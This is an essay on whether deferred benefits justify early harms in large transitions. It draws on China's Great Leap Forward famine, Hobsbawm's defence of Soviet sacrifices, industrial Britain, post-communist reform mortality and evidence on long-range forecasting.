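Mao Zedong knew the Soviet example when he announced in 1957 that China would overtake Britain in major industrial products within fifteen years. The Great Leap Forward began the following year and was meant to achieve this through mass mobilisation. People were told in one slogan that three years of hard struggle would bring ten thousand years of happiness. Planners doubled the steel target for 1958, and tens of millions of peasants left the fields to smelt metal in small furnaces or dig reservoirs. By then the state controlled the production and distribution of all food. Officials merged villages into communes, banned private stores of grain and served meals in communal kitchens.

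Local leaders competed to report record harvests. Newspapers printed photographs of children apparently standing on top of the growing rice. China's government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the later official figure was about 200 million. Leaders believed that the country had more grain than it could eat, so they reduced the area sown for the next year. Survivors remember that the kitchens served a lot of food and then suddenly ran out.

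China's grain production per head fell by about 15 percent in 1959. According to Meng and colleagues, the share of the harvest that the state took rose by 24 percent in 1958 and by another 28 percent in 1959. The state fed the grain to city workers, put it into reserves and exported some in exchange for industrial equipment. Estimates of the death toll from 1959 to 1961 range from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter, with the demographer Judith Banister estimating 30 million. Almost all of the dead lived in the countryside, and old people and young children died at the highest rates.

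The government began to respond systematically in the summer of 1960, after the worst months were over. It sent workers back to their villages, let families cook for themselves again and sometimes ignored the black market in food. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tonnes of reserves. By the calorie figures Meng and colleagues use, that much grain could keep more than 360 million people alive for a year.

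The baseline is far less disputed here than in the Soviet case. Chinese grain production had grown almost every year from 1949 to 1957, and without the Leap it would probably have kept growing. Much of the steel from the village furnaces was useless. The government abandoned the most extreme policies for good, and for the next twenty years it took between 6 and 19 percent of the harvest, compared with almost 30 percent at the peak. China's long rise out of poverty began only after 1978, and one of the first steps was to return farming to individual households.

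Comparing China with India, which had no such famine, supports providing rural clinics, clean water and basic schooling, but it does not justify the Great Leap Forward. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen calculated in 1989 that India's higher death rate in normal years meant about 3.9 million extra deaths a year, so every eight years more people died this way in India than had died in China's famine. A defender of Mao might cite this to argue for judging the revolution as a whole. But clinics, clean water and schooling help to explain why fewer Chinese people died in normal years, and China could have had them without the Leap.

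### Why the most productive regions starved

Meng and colleagues found that the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest. Allowing for the number of children and old people, they estimate that people needed about 800 to stay alive and 1,900 for heavy work and healthy child development. The average village therefore had nearly three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass death, so the famine must have come from uneven distribution rather than an overall shortage.

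Surprisingly, more people died in regions that produced more grain per head. This pattern did not appear in any other year of the period. Since officials had inflated the harvest figures, the researchers checked the result by estimating production from rainfall, temperature, land area and population. They also used the 1990 census to count how many people born in each county during the famine were still alive. Counties whose climate suited grain had fewer survivors.

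They attribute this to the quotas the state fixed in advance for each region. The state estimated a region's production from its past harvests and aimed to take everything beyond what people there needed to keep working. It therefore took a larger share from fertile regions. When the harvest fell short, officials could not easily lower the quota. The invented example below shows the result for two counties with equal populations, in kilograms of grain per person per year.

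| | Fertile county | Poor county |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Quota, leaving 200 each | 200 | 50 |
| Actual harvest, 30 percent lower | 280 | 175 |
| Left to eat | 80 | 125 |

By the researchers' figures, a person needs about 82 kilograms of grain a year to survive. Only people in the fertile county fall below that level, even though it grew much more grain than the poor county. Together, the two counties have enough for everyone, about 102 kilograms per person. If officials had reset the quotas after the harvest, the state could have taken just as much grain without anyone starving.

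Meng and colleagues estimate that this rigid system explains between 32 and 43 percent of the deaths. An earlier study by James Kung and Shuo Chen attributed about 16 percent to the political radicalism of provincial leaders. Other causes, including the waste in the kitchens and the loss of farm labour to steelmaking, could account for much of the rest. Still, a third or more of the deaths seem to have come from a plan in which officials relied on a forecast to decide how much the peasants could spare, before anyone knew how much they would harvest.

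### How the promise hid the evidence

A leader who expects a harsh transition to bring later benefits will also expect some suffering first. Early reports of hunger match what he expected, so they give him no reason to stop. If the hunger gets much worse than he expected, he can blame sabotage. Stalin did this in May 1933, after the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to him about starvation and torture in the villages of the Don. Stalin sent some grain but replied that the grain growers were waging a silent war against Soviet power.

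In China, the belief in abundance made the shortage almost impossible to report. If a county had announced an enormous harvest and then couldn't fill its quota, officials concluded that the peasants were hiding grain and sent out search parties, which were sometimes very violent. Officials took even an empty barn as evidence that the grain was well hidden. Admitting that the grain did not exist was more dangerous for local leaders who had claimed more of it.

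The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to Mao in July 1959, before most of the famine deaths. Mao circulated the letter, had Peng dismissed and began a campaign against "rightists" who shared his doubts. Officials who saw this had reason not to report bad news. That autumn the state took a larger share of a smaller harvest, and deaths peaked the following spring.

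After the famine, the government blamed bad weather and corrupt local officials. In later official texts quoted in The New York Review of Books, it admitted to "excessive economic targets" and "boastfulness", and also cited natural disasters and the withdrawal of Soviet aid, but it didn't state how many people died. The Soviet government went further when its January 1937 census found millions fewer people than the leadership had predicted. It suppressed the results and had several of the statisticians shot.

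Belief in the future was only part of the cause. Meng and colleagues stress that the Chinese state was weak and had poor communications, so it could not have adjusted its quotas quickly even if nobody had lied. Many officials were probably just afraid. But in both countries the leaders' confidence in the result determined which reports were safe to make, and it led to the removal of the people most likely to correct the forecast.

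Supporters abroad, who had nothing to fear, reasoned the same way. The sociologist Peter Berger (1983) called utopianism unfalsifiable, because each disappointment sent believers looking for true socialism somewhere else: "If not Russia, then China", and after China, Cuba. The historian Eugene Genovese, once such a supporter himself, later admitted that he and others had thought capitalism incapable of overcoming its problems but had trusted that socialism "would solve its own" (quoted in Massie, *Eric Hobsbawm and the Fatal Appeal of Revolution*). Because they assumed that only socialism's failures were temporary, no amount of failure could change how they compared the two systems.

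### Hobsbawm's answer

The book Genovese was reviewing was by Eric Hobsbawm, a widely admired historian who had been a communist since his youth. In a 1994 television interview, Michael Ignatieff asked Hobsbawm whether knowing that millions of people were dying in the Soviet experiment would have made a difference to his commitment in 1934. According to the transcript in Samizdata's *The face of the enemy* (2003), which is fuller than most accounts, Hobsbawm first called this an academic question that he couldn't answer as a historian, then said, "Probably not." He explained that mass murder and suffering were universal at the time, so he would still have backed "the chance of a new world being born in great suffering".

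Looking back, Hobsbawm judged that the sacrifices had been "excessive by almost any standard" and "probably only marginally worthwhile", since the Soviet Union turned out not to be the beginning of a world revolution. He said he was not sure that judgment would hold if it had been. When Ignatieff then asked whether the loss of fifteen or twenty million people might have been justified if "the radiant tomorrow" had been created, Hobsbawm said yes.

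People usually quote only that last word, but his earlier answers are easier to criticise. His case for backing the revolution in 1934 rested on a gamble, but he gave no probability of success. He described the alternative as universal mass murder, which made the gamble look better, because almost any gamble seems worth taking if the alternative is bad enough. That description was an exaggeration in 1934, when most of Europe was poor and frightened but not starving, and Hitler's mass killings had not begun.

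It is also odd to call the sacrifices both excessive and marginally worthwhile. The two judgements are consistent, since a person can overpay for a house and still be glad to have bought it. But if the sacrifices were excessive, fewer deaths would have been enough, and nothing justified the additional ones.

In his final question, Ignatieff supposes that the radiant future arrived and invites the listener to suppose that the deaths brought it about. But a world revolution could have succeeded in spite of the famine, just as a country can win a war in spite of a massacre by its own troops. Hobsbawm would have done better to ask what the deaths had contributed. Instead, his "yes" committed him to the view that enough happiness later can justify killing millions of people now. Most consequentialists also hold this view, though few would say so publicly.

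Massie thinks the answer was at least honest, and that many people would find the question harder than they like to admit. He points out that Churchill too thought defeating Nazism and preserving the British Empire was worth the loss of fifteen or twenty million Soviet citizens. According to History Today's review of *Eric Hobsbawm*, Hobsbawm made a similar comparison on BBC radio's *Desert Island Discs*, saying that the chance of a communist utopia had been worth millions of lives, just as the defeat of Hitler had been worth immense sacrifices.

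The comparison is weaker than it looks. The German army killed most of the people who died on the Soviet side and would have gone on killing if the Soviet Union had surrendered, whereas the peasants of 1933 died because their own government took their food, and would have lived if it had stopped. Hobsbawm knew this history well and wrote about it. His *Age of Extremes*, published in the year of the Ignatieff interview, describes Stalin's terror as recognising no limits, but he had already decided that the harm could not settle the matter.

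Massie also mentions the fallacy of sunk costs, the mistake of continuing something because of what one has already put into it. He writes that the new Jerusalem is never finished and that to walk away is to betray everyone who has already suffered for it. Each death then becomes a reason to continue, which would help to explain Berlin's remark that the habit of breaking eggs grows.

### Berger and the calculus of pain

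Berger's *Pyramids of Sacrifice* (1974), written nine years before he mocked the search for true socialism, is about governments that sacrifice one generation to the next. The title refers to the pyramids of ancient Mexico, where priests killed people to keep the world going. Integral World explains the sacrificial pyramid as a metaphor for placing human beings beneath an abstraction such as History or Progress. Berger thought that development planners were also sacrificing people, based on theories no better founded than the priests'.

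Berger compared Brazil and China. Brazil's military rulers, who took power in 1964, oversaw growth of about 10 percent a year from 1968 to 1973. They also banned strikes and held down the minimum wage, while income shifted towards the richest tenth of the population. Their defenders said the cake had to grow before anyone could divide it. China's rulers promised equality instead, and killed or imprisoned people who stood in the way of the revolution. Berger rejected both approaches, arguing that each sacrificed at least one generation for benefits that only a theory guaranteed.

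*Cheering for Capitalism* (2023) describes the two tests Berger proposed instead. The *calculus of pain* requires planners to avoid human suffering, and the *calculus of meaning* requires them to respect the values of the people whose lives they are changing. First Things' *Christians and Economic Development* adds that the benefits had to reach the poorest people without violating human rights. Berger also argued that governments nearly always act on inadequate knowledge, so they should be very reluctant to choose policies that would cause people great harm. Karl Popper had made a related case against utopian planning.

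Berger's calculus of pain is less precise than its name suggests, because he gave no rule for weighing one person's hunger against another's imprisonment, or pain now against pain later. If planners added up all the suffering, they could still justify a famine by pointing to the diseases that a richer country would one day cure. The test is useful mainly because it requires planners to start with the known harm to particular people and treat the later gains as a forecast. To apply it fairly, they must also count the pain of leaving things as they are, which can be very great in a poor country.

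Berger also lacked the most important number, the death toll of China's famine, which the Chinese government was still concealing in 1974. Coale's estimate, the lowest of the three, appeared only in 1981. Without it, Brazil and China could look roughly comparable. In 2014 Brazil's National Truth Commission named 434 people whom the dictatorship had killed or made to disappear, and estimated that more than 8,000 indigenous people had also died through the state's actions or neglect. Poverty under the regime killed more people, though nobody has counted them as exactly. Even so, far more people died in China, and Berger was wrong to treat the two countries even-handedly, though he could hardly have avoided the mistake. Governments that impose the largest sacrifices are often best placed to hide them, so anyone who applies his test while the sacrifice is still going on will tend to underestimate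 the pain.

His hope for a compromise between capitalism and socialism did not last either. In a 1984 Commentary article quoted in First Things, he admitted that he had had only "some vague notion of a 'third way'" and said he was now much less even-handed. Two years later he called capitalism "the morally safer bet", as *Cheering for Capitalism* reports. The rapid growth of East Asian economies such as South Korea and Taiwan had impressed him, and he found no socialist developing country that had done as well.

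Some of Berger's new allies wanted him to go further. In a letter to Commentary, the journalist Paul Gigot doubted that capitalism had failed in any developing country. Where growth was slow, as in the Philippines, he blamed government interference. He may be right about the Philippines, but explaining every failure this way makes capitalism as unfalsifiable as the socialism Berger had mocked the year before. South Korea's government also interfered a great deal, by directing credit to the industries it favoured, yet its economy grew very fast.

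South Korea and Taiwan were also dictatorships for most of their rapid growth, so they failed Berger's test on human rights. But both redistributed land to small farmers early on, and their poor shared in the growth far more than Brazil's did. They grew about as fast as Brazil and for much longer, while Brazil ran into a debt crisis in the 1980s. The evidence that persuaded Berger to favour capitalism therefore also supports his original complaint about Brazil, because it suggests that the country could have grown as quickly without making its poorest people wait.

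## Do transitions that ended well show that their early harms were worth it?

Britain and Poland offer better support than Stalin or Mao for the claim that later benefits can justify early harm. Britain's industrial revolution brought child labour and filthy cities, but it also began a rise in living standards that has since reached most of the world. Poland's return to capitalism put more than two million people out of work, but a generation later the country was far richer than it had ever been. Even though the gains came in both countries, the harm may not have produced them, and a gentler route might have achieved them too.

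### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, who later co-wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, studied Manchester's workers in the early 1840s and accused the factory owners of growing rich on their misery. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, thinks the accusation had some merit. Between 1780 and 1840, Britain's output per worker rose by 46 percent, while real wages (what people's pay could buy) rose by only 12 percent. Engels did not foresee that over the next sixty years real wages would rise by 123 percent, more than the 90 percent rise in output per worker.

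Allen argues that the decades of low pay made the later rise in pay possible. In his model, new machines raised output only if investment in factories, houses and canals kept up. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so more investment required more profit. The return on capital rose from about 10 percent a year to more than 20, and saving rose with it. By the middle of the century, Britain had enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and wages began to grow as fast as output. Allen's argument is stronger than most defenses of early harm because it explains how the loss could have led to the gain.

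But historians disagree about the figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, reopened the question partly because economists were citing Allen's pause as a warning about AI. He found that Allen's method should have given a 39 percent rise in output per worker. The 12 percent rise in wages comes from Charles Feinstein's estimates, while those of Gregory Clark, and of Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, are much higher.

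| Measure, 1780 to 1840 | Rise |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, original figure | 46 percent |
| Output per worker, corrected figure | 39 percent |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12 percent |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with revised prices | 18 percent |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35 percent |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5 percent |

In Clark's figures, workers' wages grew more than output per worker. Allen replies that wage growth pauses even in Clark's series, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the more optimistic estimates.

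Crafts raises the more serious objection that the extra profits didn't come out of wages. British workers made goods such as cotton cloth, which was getting much cheaper, but the goods they bought fell in price more slowly. Their pay therefore bought little more than before, even though their share of national income stayed about the same, at 56 percent in 1800 and 60 percent in 1860. Profits rose from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but landowners' share fell by almost as much, from 22 to 8.5 percent. Foreigners who bought the cheaper cloth probably got some of the gains that workers missed. If Crafts is right, workers' hardship did little to finance the prosperity that followed.

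Whether slow wage growth was a harm of industrialisation also depends on how wages would have changed without it. Britain's population grew by more than 1 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, over twice the rate that the earlier economy could have supported without a fall in wages. Crafts calculates that the extra people would have reduced wages by about a quarter in that earlier economy. Instead, wages rose by about 12 percent, which left workers earning about 50 percent more than they would have otherwise. Allen's own simulations support this, because the pause in wage growth almost disappears when he removes the population growth. Industrialisation may therefore have prevented a fall in wages rather than slowed their growth.

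### Harms that the wage figures leave out

An average wage can hide what happened to particular trades. Handloom weavers earned 276 pence a week in 1805, when spinning machines had made yarn plentiful. By 1830, when power looms were taking their work, weavers earned 75 pence. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. A weaver who was 30 in 1805 would have been 65, if still alive, when wages in general began to rise quickly.

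The hardship also showed in people's height and life expectancy. *Transition from Plan to Market, Height and Well-Being* (Adserà, Dalla Pozza and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier research on what stunts children's growth. One study found that men's average height in England fell during the industrial revolution, and that some men were still growing at 23, a sign of poor nutrition in childhood. Another found that men from the British districts that burned the most coal were about 2.2 centimetres shorter than men from those that burned the least. William Farr, who compiled England's early life tables, estimated life expectancy at birth in 1841 at about 45 years in Surrey and 26 in Liverpool.

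Britain built its cities as cheaply as possible, which spread disease but left somewhat more money for machines. By Allen's figures, though, capitalists saved only a fifth of their profits. Taxing some of the rest would have paid for drains and clean water without taking much from investment. Britain could afford this, since its wages were already among the highest in Europe and Asia in the eighteenth century.

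Cleaning up the cities took political reform as well as higher wages. Parliament restricted child labour in textile mills in 1833, repealed the tariffs that kept bread expensive in 1846, and passed a national public health law in 1848. Many town councils didn't build proper sewers and waterworks until the 1870s, after Parliament had given the vote to many working men. Adserà and colleagues cite a study that found that extending the vote in Europe made men 0.7 to 1 centimetre taller on average, because inequality fell and more people had health insurance. Growth made these reforms easier to afford, but industry kept growing after each of them, so its growth can hardly have depended on the conditions they ended.

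British wages also don't measure the harm to the enslaved people in the American South who grew most of the cotton that Lancashire spun. Historians still argue about how much slavery sped up the industry's early growth. But the United States abolished slavery in 1865, and by 1880 the South was growing more cotton than it had in 1860. Many of the growers were still poor and in debt to landowners, but these later harvests show that the mills could get their cotton without slavery.

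### The valley of tears

Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and their successors freed prices, cut subsidies and began to sell off state factories. Jeffrey Sachs, an American economist who helped design several of these programmes, warned that people would suffer before they benefited. In *Crossing the Valley of Tears in East European Reform* (1991), he took the phrase "valley of tears" from the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf and wrote that "several years must pass before the fruits of reform are widely evident". He pointed out that West Germans blamed Ludwig Erhard for high unemployment in 1950, two years into his reforms, and only later credited him with an economic miracle.

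Sachs wanted better unemployment benefits and pensions, at least $3 billion more in Western aid each year, and a clear path into the European Community. He never suggested that the suffering was useful. But he also said that the time a country spent in the valley would depend on how bold and consistent its reforms were, and that a country that wavered could get lost there, as he thought Argentina had been for forty-five years. So if a country suffered for much longer than he expected, his supporters could always say that it had wavered.

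Poland came close to what he had promised. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Myth of Output Collapse After Communism* (2000), Poland was the first of these countries to return to growth. It took two years, while Ukraine took eight. Poland's output passed its 1989 level in 1996. Russia freed most of its prices in January 1992 and didn't regain its earlier output until about 2007.

The difference in deaths was even greater. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* (Grigoriev, Jasilionis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the yearly death rate among Russian men aged 20 to 64 rose from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994. In Poland the rate rose throughout the 1980s but began to fall around 1990. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate of 7 million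 extra premature deaths in the former Soviet states between 1990 and 1995, 4 million of them in Russia.

Official figures probably exaggerate the economic collapse. The economist Aslund (2001) argues that output fell much less than they show, because communist managers had reported goods that were shoddy or didn't exist, and many new private firms later hid their sales from the tax office. But correcting the output figures doesn't make the rise in deaths any smaller.

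### Did reform cause the deaths?

Some of the deaths would have happened without the reforms. *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia* traces the crisis back to the mid-1960s. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from 64.4 years in 1965 to 61.7 in 1984, then recovered during Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol. The campaign ended abruptly, vodka became easy to get again, and by 1994 men's life expectancy had fallen to 57.4. Some of the men who drank themselves to death in the early 1990s might have died sooner without the campaign.

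Researchers have argued most fiercely about the sale of state firms. Stuckler, King and McKee compared countries in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (2009) and concluded that rapid privatisation had contributed to the deaths. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski tested that conclusion on the same data in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* (2010). The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach found that the link disappeared after modest changes to the method, such as allowing for trends already under way in each country.

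Azarova and colleagues, a team that included all three of the original researchers, then tried to settle the question with data on individuals. They matched ten Russian towns whose main employer was privatised within two years with ten similar towns where privatisation was slow or partial. Interviewers asked nearly 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and partners. Between 1992 and 1998, working-age men died at a 13 percent higher rate in the towns that privatised quickly. The margin of error runs from 1 to 26 percent, so the true effect could be very small. Even a 13 percent effect would account for only a small part of the increase in Russia as a whole, where the death rate rose by more than two-thirds.

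Poland freed its prices as suddenly as Russia did. The World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* notes that *The Economist* cited Poland against Stuckler and colleagues, because the country had gone through "shock therapy" without a similar rise in deaths. But Poland had advantages that Russia lacked. Most of its farms had stayed in private hands under communism, Western governments cancelled half of what it owed them, and it could hope to join the European Community. It also sold its large firms more slowly. We therefore can't use the comparison to identify exactly which policies killed people in Russia, but it does show that a country could leave communism without deaths on that scale.

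Most economists did not expect such different results. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, lists the surprises, which included the size of the fall in output, Russia's continuing decline and China's rapid growth by a different route. Russia couldn't simply have copied China, where most people still worked on farms and the Communist Party kept firm control. Many advisers had treated the gains as certain, because capitalism had clearly outperformed central planning. They wanted governments to act quickly and make the reforms irreversible before opponents could organise. Roland favours a more gradual approach, with reforms that a country can undo, because the whole transition might go badly. Irreversible reforms stop a country from giving up before the gains arrive, but they also stop it from turning back if the gains will never come, and the two situations can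 look the same for the first few years.

### The children of the transition

The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development reported in its *Transition Report 2016-17* (2016) that people born in formerly communist countries at the start of the transition grew up about a centimetre shorter than people born just before or after it. Genes explain most of the variation in height between individuals, but they can't explain a sudden dip among people born in particular years. The bank takes the dip as evidence of severe hardship.

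Adserà and colleagues used a survey of more than 50,000 households in 34 countries to study people who were newborn or one year old when their government freed prices. In separate Russian data, children of the same ages at the time were shorter even than their own siblings, after allowing for age. Lower incomes, worse health care and a shortage of meat explain part of the gap. For comparison, a study found that people born during the Soviet famine of the 1930s were 1 to 3 centimetres shorter. Adserà and colleagues leave open whether the reforms caused the hardship or it came from an old system that was already bankrupt.

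The same people are now better educated than others and more satisfied with their lives. Their case supports the idea of deferred benefits better than most, because those who suffered early also gained later, as surgical patients do. But there is no reason to think that going hungry as babies made them better educated. A government could have given their mothers milk and meat and still provided the schools.

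The gains were also uneven. By 2016, average incomes in the region were about 50 percent higher than in 1989, but incomes among the poorest 23 percent of people in post-communist countries were still lower than they had been 27 years earlier. In the report's foreword, Sergei Guriev, the bank's chief economist and a co-author of the height study, recalled the early belief that short-term pain was "a price worth paying". He still thought that reasoning was correct, but added that reformers need to bring benefits to the majority straight away.

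### Asteroids and oxygen

Nature seems to offer much larger examples. About 66 million years ago an asteroid struck what is now Mexico and wiped out roughly three-quarters of all species, including every dinosaur except the birds. Mammals had lived alongside dinosaurs for more than 150 million years, and nearly all had stayed small. After the impact they spread into the niches the dinosaurs had left, and one branch eventually led to us.

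An older example is the rise of oxygen, which began to build up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago as a waste product of bacteria that lived on sunlight. It was poisonous to many microbes that had evolved without it. But organisms that could use it got perhaps fifteen times as much energy from the same food, and large animals could not exist without it.

People call these catastrophes fruitful because so much of what we value came after them, but the delays were very long. Some mammals regained their former size within about 100,000 years of the asteroid, but the number of species took up to 10 million years to recover, more than thirty times as long as our species has existed. Recovery from the worst mass extinction, which killed more than 80 percent of marine species about 252 million years ago, also took millions of years. The first animals appeared more than 1.5 billion years after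 oxygen began to build up.

The two examples also differ in whether the harm itself produced the benefit. Oxygen made large animals possible, and the poisoning of other microbes contributed little or nothing to that. Nobody knows how many microbes died, and descendants of some survivors still live in mud and in our intestines. In the case of the asteroid, the deaths themselves seem to have given mammals their chance. That makes it the closer parallel to a dead zone, but we have no idea what would have evolved if the asteroid had missed, and it might have been something better than us.

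Nobody decided to send the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, so there was no decision to justify. But suppose someone could have deflected it. She would have known that letting it hit would kill most of the animals on Earth, and she would have had no reason to predict that a few small mammals would survive and have descendants who wrote symphonies. Given what she knew, letting it hit would have been a terrible decision. Anyone who wanted to let an asteroid hit Earth today because the last one turned out so well would also be forgetting that this time it would kill us.

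### Why the past looks worthwhile from here

We know about these catastrophes because life survived them. If a planet's first great extinction killed everything on it, no one would evolve there later to conclude that it had led to something good. This is an extreme case of *survivorship bias*, the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted while overlooking those that disappeared.

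The same bias affects how people judge human transitions. Suppose a hundred towns each adopt a painful scheme that makes one town in five rich and ruins the rest. A century later, each rich town has 100,000 people and each ruined one has 1,000. About 96 percent of the people then live in towns where the scheme worked, even though it ruined four towns in five. If they all vote on whether their ancestors were right to try it, a large majority will probably say yes.

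A fair test of whether sacrifice pays has to include the Xhosa cattle killing as well as Britain and Poland. In 1856 a teenage prophet named Nongqawuse told the Xhosa people of southern Africa that if they killed their cattle and stopped planting, the dead would rise and bring new herds and grain. The Xhosa had lost land in a series of wars with the British, and a lung disease was already killing their animals. They slaughtered about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. When the promised day passed without the new herds, many believers blamed neighbours who had refused to kill their cattle. Sachs had far better reasons for his forecast, but anyone could have explained away its failure in the same way, by blaming people who wavered.

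The EBRD found that people in formerly communist countries, who used to be less happy than others with similar incomes, are now just as satisfied with their lives. It notes that this is partly because people in countries such as Germany and Italy have become less satisfied. Surveys also reach only survivors, so the 2016 answers leave out the men who died in 1994. Height data leave out the babies who died, so the average height of those who lived may understate how bad the early years were.

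### Gauguin and the limits of regret

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that some choices can be justified only by how they turn out. In *Moral Luck* (1976) he imagines a painter, loosely modelled on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his wife and children to paint in Tahiti. The painter can't know beforehand whether he has the talent to become a great artist. If he succeeds, Williams thinks, that may justify his choice, but if he turns out to lack the talent, nothing will. If he is injured on the voyage and never paints again, he has failed through bad luck, which doesn't show that he was wrong to try.

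Hobsbawm judged the Soviet Union in much the same way when he called its sacrifices only marginally worthwhile because no world revolution had followed. An admirer of Russia's reformers could also use Williams's point about bad luck, and say that the plan was sound but the West never sent enough money. But Williams thought that even if the painter succeeds and doesn't regret his choice, his family may still have a just complaint, and he may have no answer that they ought to accept. His family at least survived and could complain, unlike people whom a government starves to death for the sake of a better future.

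R. Jay Wallace, in *The View from Here* (2013), goes further and denies that success justifies the painter's choice at all. He thinks it only changes what the painter can regret. Wallace discusses a case of Parfit's in which a girl of fourteen decides to have a child, although she could have given a child a much better start if she had waited. Years later she loves her son and can't wish that she had waited, because then he would not exist. Her decision was still a bad one, for the reasons anyone could have given her at the time.

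Most of us are in her position when we look back at history, because different people would have been born without its great upheavals. Wallace argues that if we are wholeheartedly glad to be alive, we are committed to being glad of whatever our lives required, including terrible injustices. He finds this disturbing, and does not think it makes the injustices any less wrong. One might deny that we are committed to this, because a person can be grateful for her life and still wish, for the victims' sake, that history had gone differently. On either view, being glad of the result is no reason to think that the people who caused the harm were right.

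## How well can anyone predict benefits decades ahead?

People deciding on a transition have only forecasts of how it will turn out. Most deferred benefits are decades away, and very few researchers have checked how accurate forecasts are over such long periods.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997, how likely each of about twenty countries was to test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The forecasts could not be fully scored until 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Over 25 years, change happened in 12 percent of the nuclear cases and 23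 percent of the border cases.

The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the change happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. They compared the forecasts with a simple rule that gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries that changed. The rule had an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that share.

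| Forecast | Simple rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 10 and 25 years, both groups beat the rule on both subjects. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error at 25 years was half the rule's. They gave an average probability of 72 percent to the cases in which a country went nuclear, and 9 percent to the rest. On borders, specialist knowledge didn't help, and the forecasters' advantage over the rule shrank from about a third at 10 years to about an eighth at 25.

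Some people can predict some subjects 25 years ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues admit that they made the test easy. They chose things that change slowly, and the period was fairly calm. The sample was also small, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. Predicting whether a poor country will be prosperous a generation after a revolution is much harder than predicting whether Pakistan, which already had a weapons programme, would test a bomb.

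Forecasts of rare disasters are especially hard to judge. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11 percent that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the others gave 18 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse. We can observe only one outcome, so we can't tell whether the specialists understood the danger better or were just lucky. The worst outcomes of a large transition are also rare disasters, and a good record on ordinary events is little evidence that a forecaster has judged their chances correctly.

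The forecasters also didn't have to predict what would happen if somebody acted differently. A specialist might correctly predict that Pakistan would test a bomb without knowing whether tougher sanctions would have stopped it. Anyone who recommends a transition needs two forecasts, one for the world with the transition and one for the baseline. At most one can be compared with what happened.

In a review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser looked at forecasts made ten or more years ahead. His main conclusion, quoted in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting*, was that it is "difficult to learn much of value" from past forecasting exercises. He found that many forecasts were too vague to score or impossible to check, and that few of the forecasters had said how confident they were.

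### Does early trouble lead to larger benefits?

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people underestimate both how hard a project will be and how well they can solve problems. They discover the difficulties only when it is too late to turn back, and in his view the creativity they then find more than makes up for the extra cost. He called this the *hiding hand*. One of his eleven cases was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. The bamboo it used flowered and died soon after the mill opened, so the managers had to find other supplies, and Hirschman thought the mill was better off as a result.

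Hirschman was writing about development projects and distrusted plans to remake whole societies. But someone defending a painful transition could borrow his idea and treat early hardship as a sign that larger benefits will follow.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects at Oxford, is more pessimistic about them. Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (2019) quotes his "iron law": "Over budget, over time, over and over again." He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 dams, railways, roads and other projects in 104 countries. Costs were on average 39 percent higher than planners had forecast when they decided to build, and benefits were 10 percent lower. If planners expect a project to return $1.50 per dollar spent, errors of that size reduce the return to about 97 cents.

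Figures for both costs and benefits were available for 327 of the projects. In 22 percent of these, benefits exceeded the forecast by more than costs did, as Hirschman would have expected. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, for example, cost 45 percent more than planned, but its benefits were 90 percent higher. The other 78 percent did not fit his pattern. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, accepts that the hiding hand exists, but says Hirschman was wrong to call it typical. Several of the projects Hirschman considered successes, including the paper mill, failed shortly after he finished his study.

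Critics of the method include Lepenies (2018), who thinks it was a mistake to judge Hirschman's kind of scholarship by large-sample statistics. That objection might apply to Hirschman's stories, but not to his claim about what people "typically" do, which is a claim about frequency.

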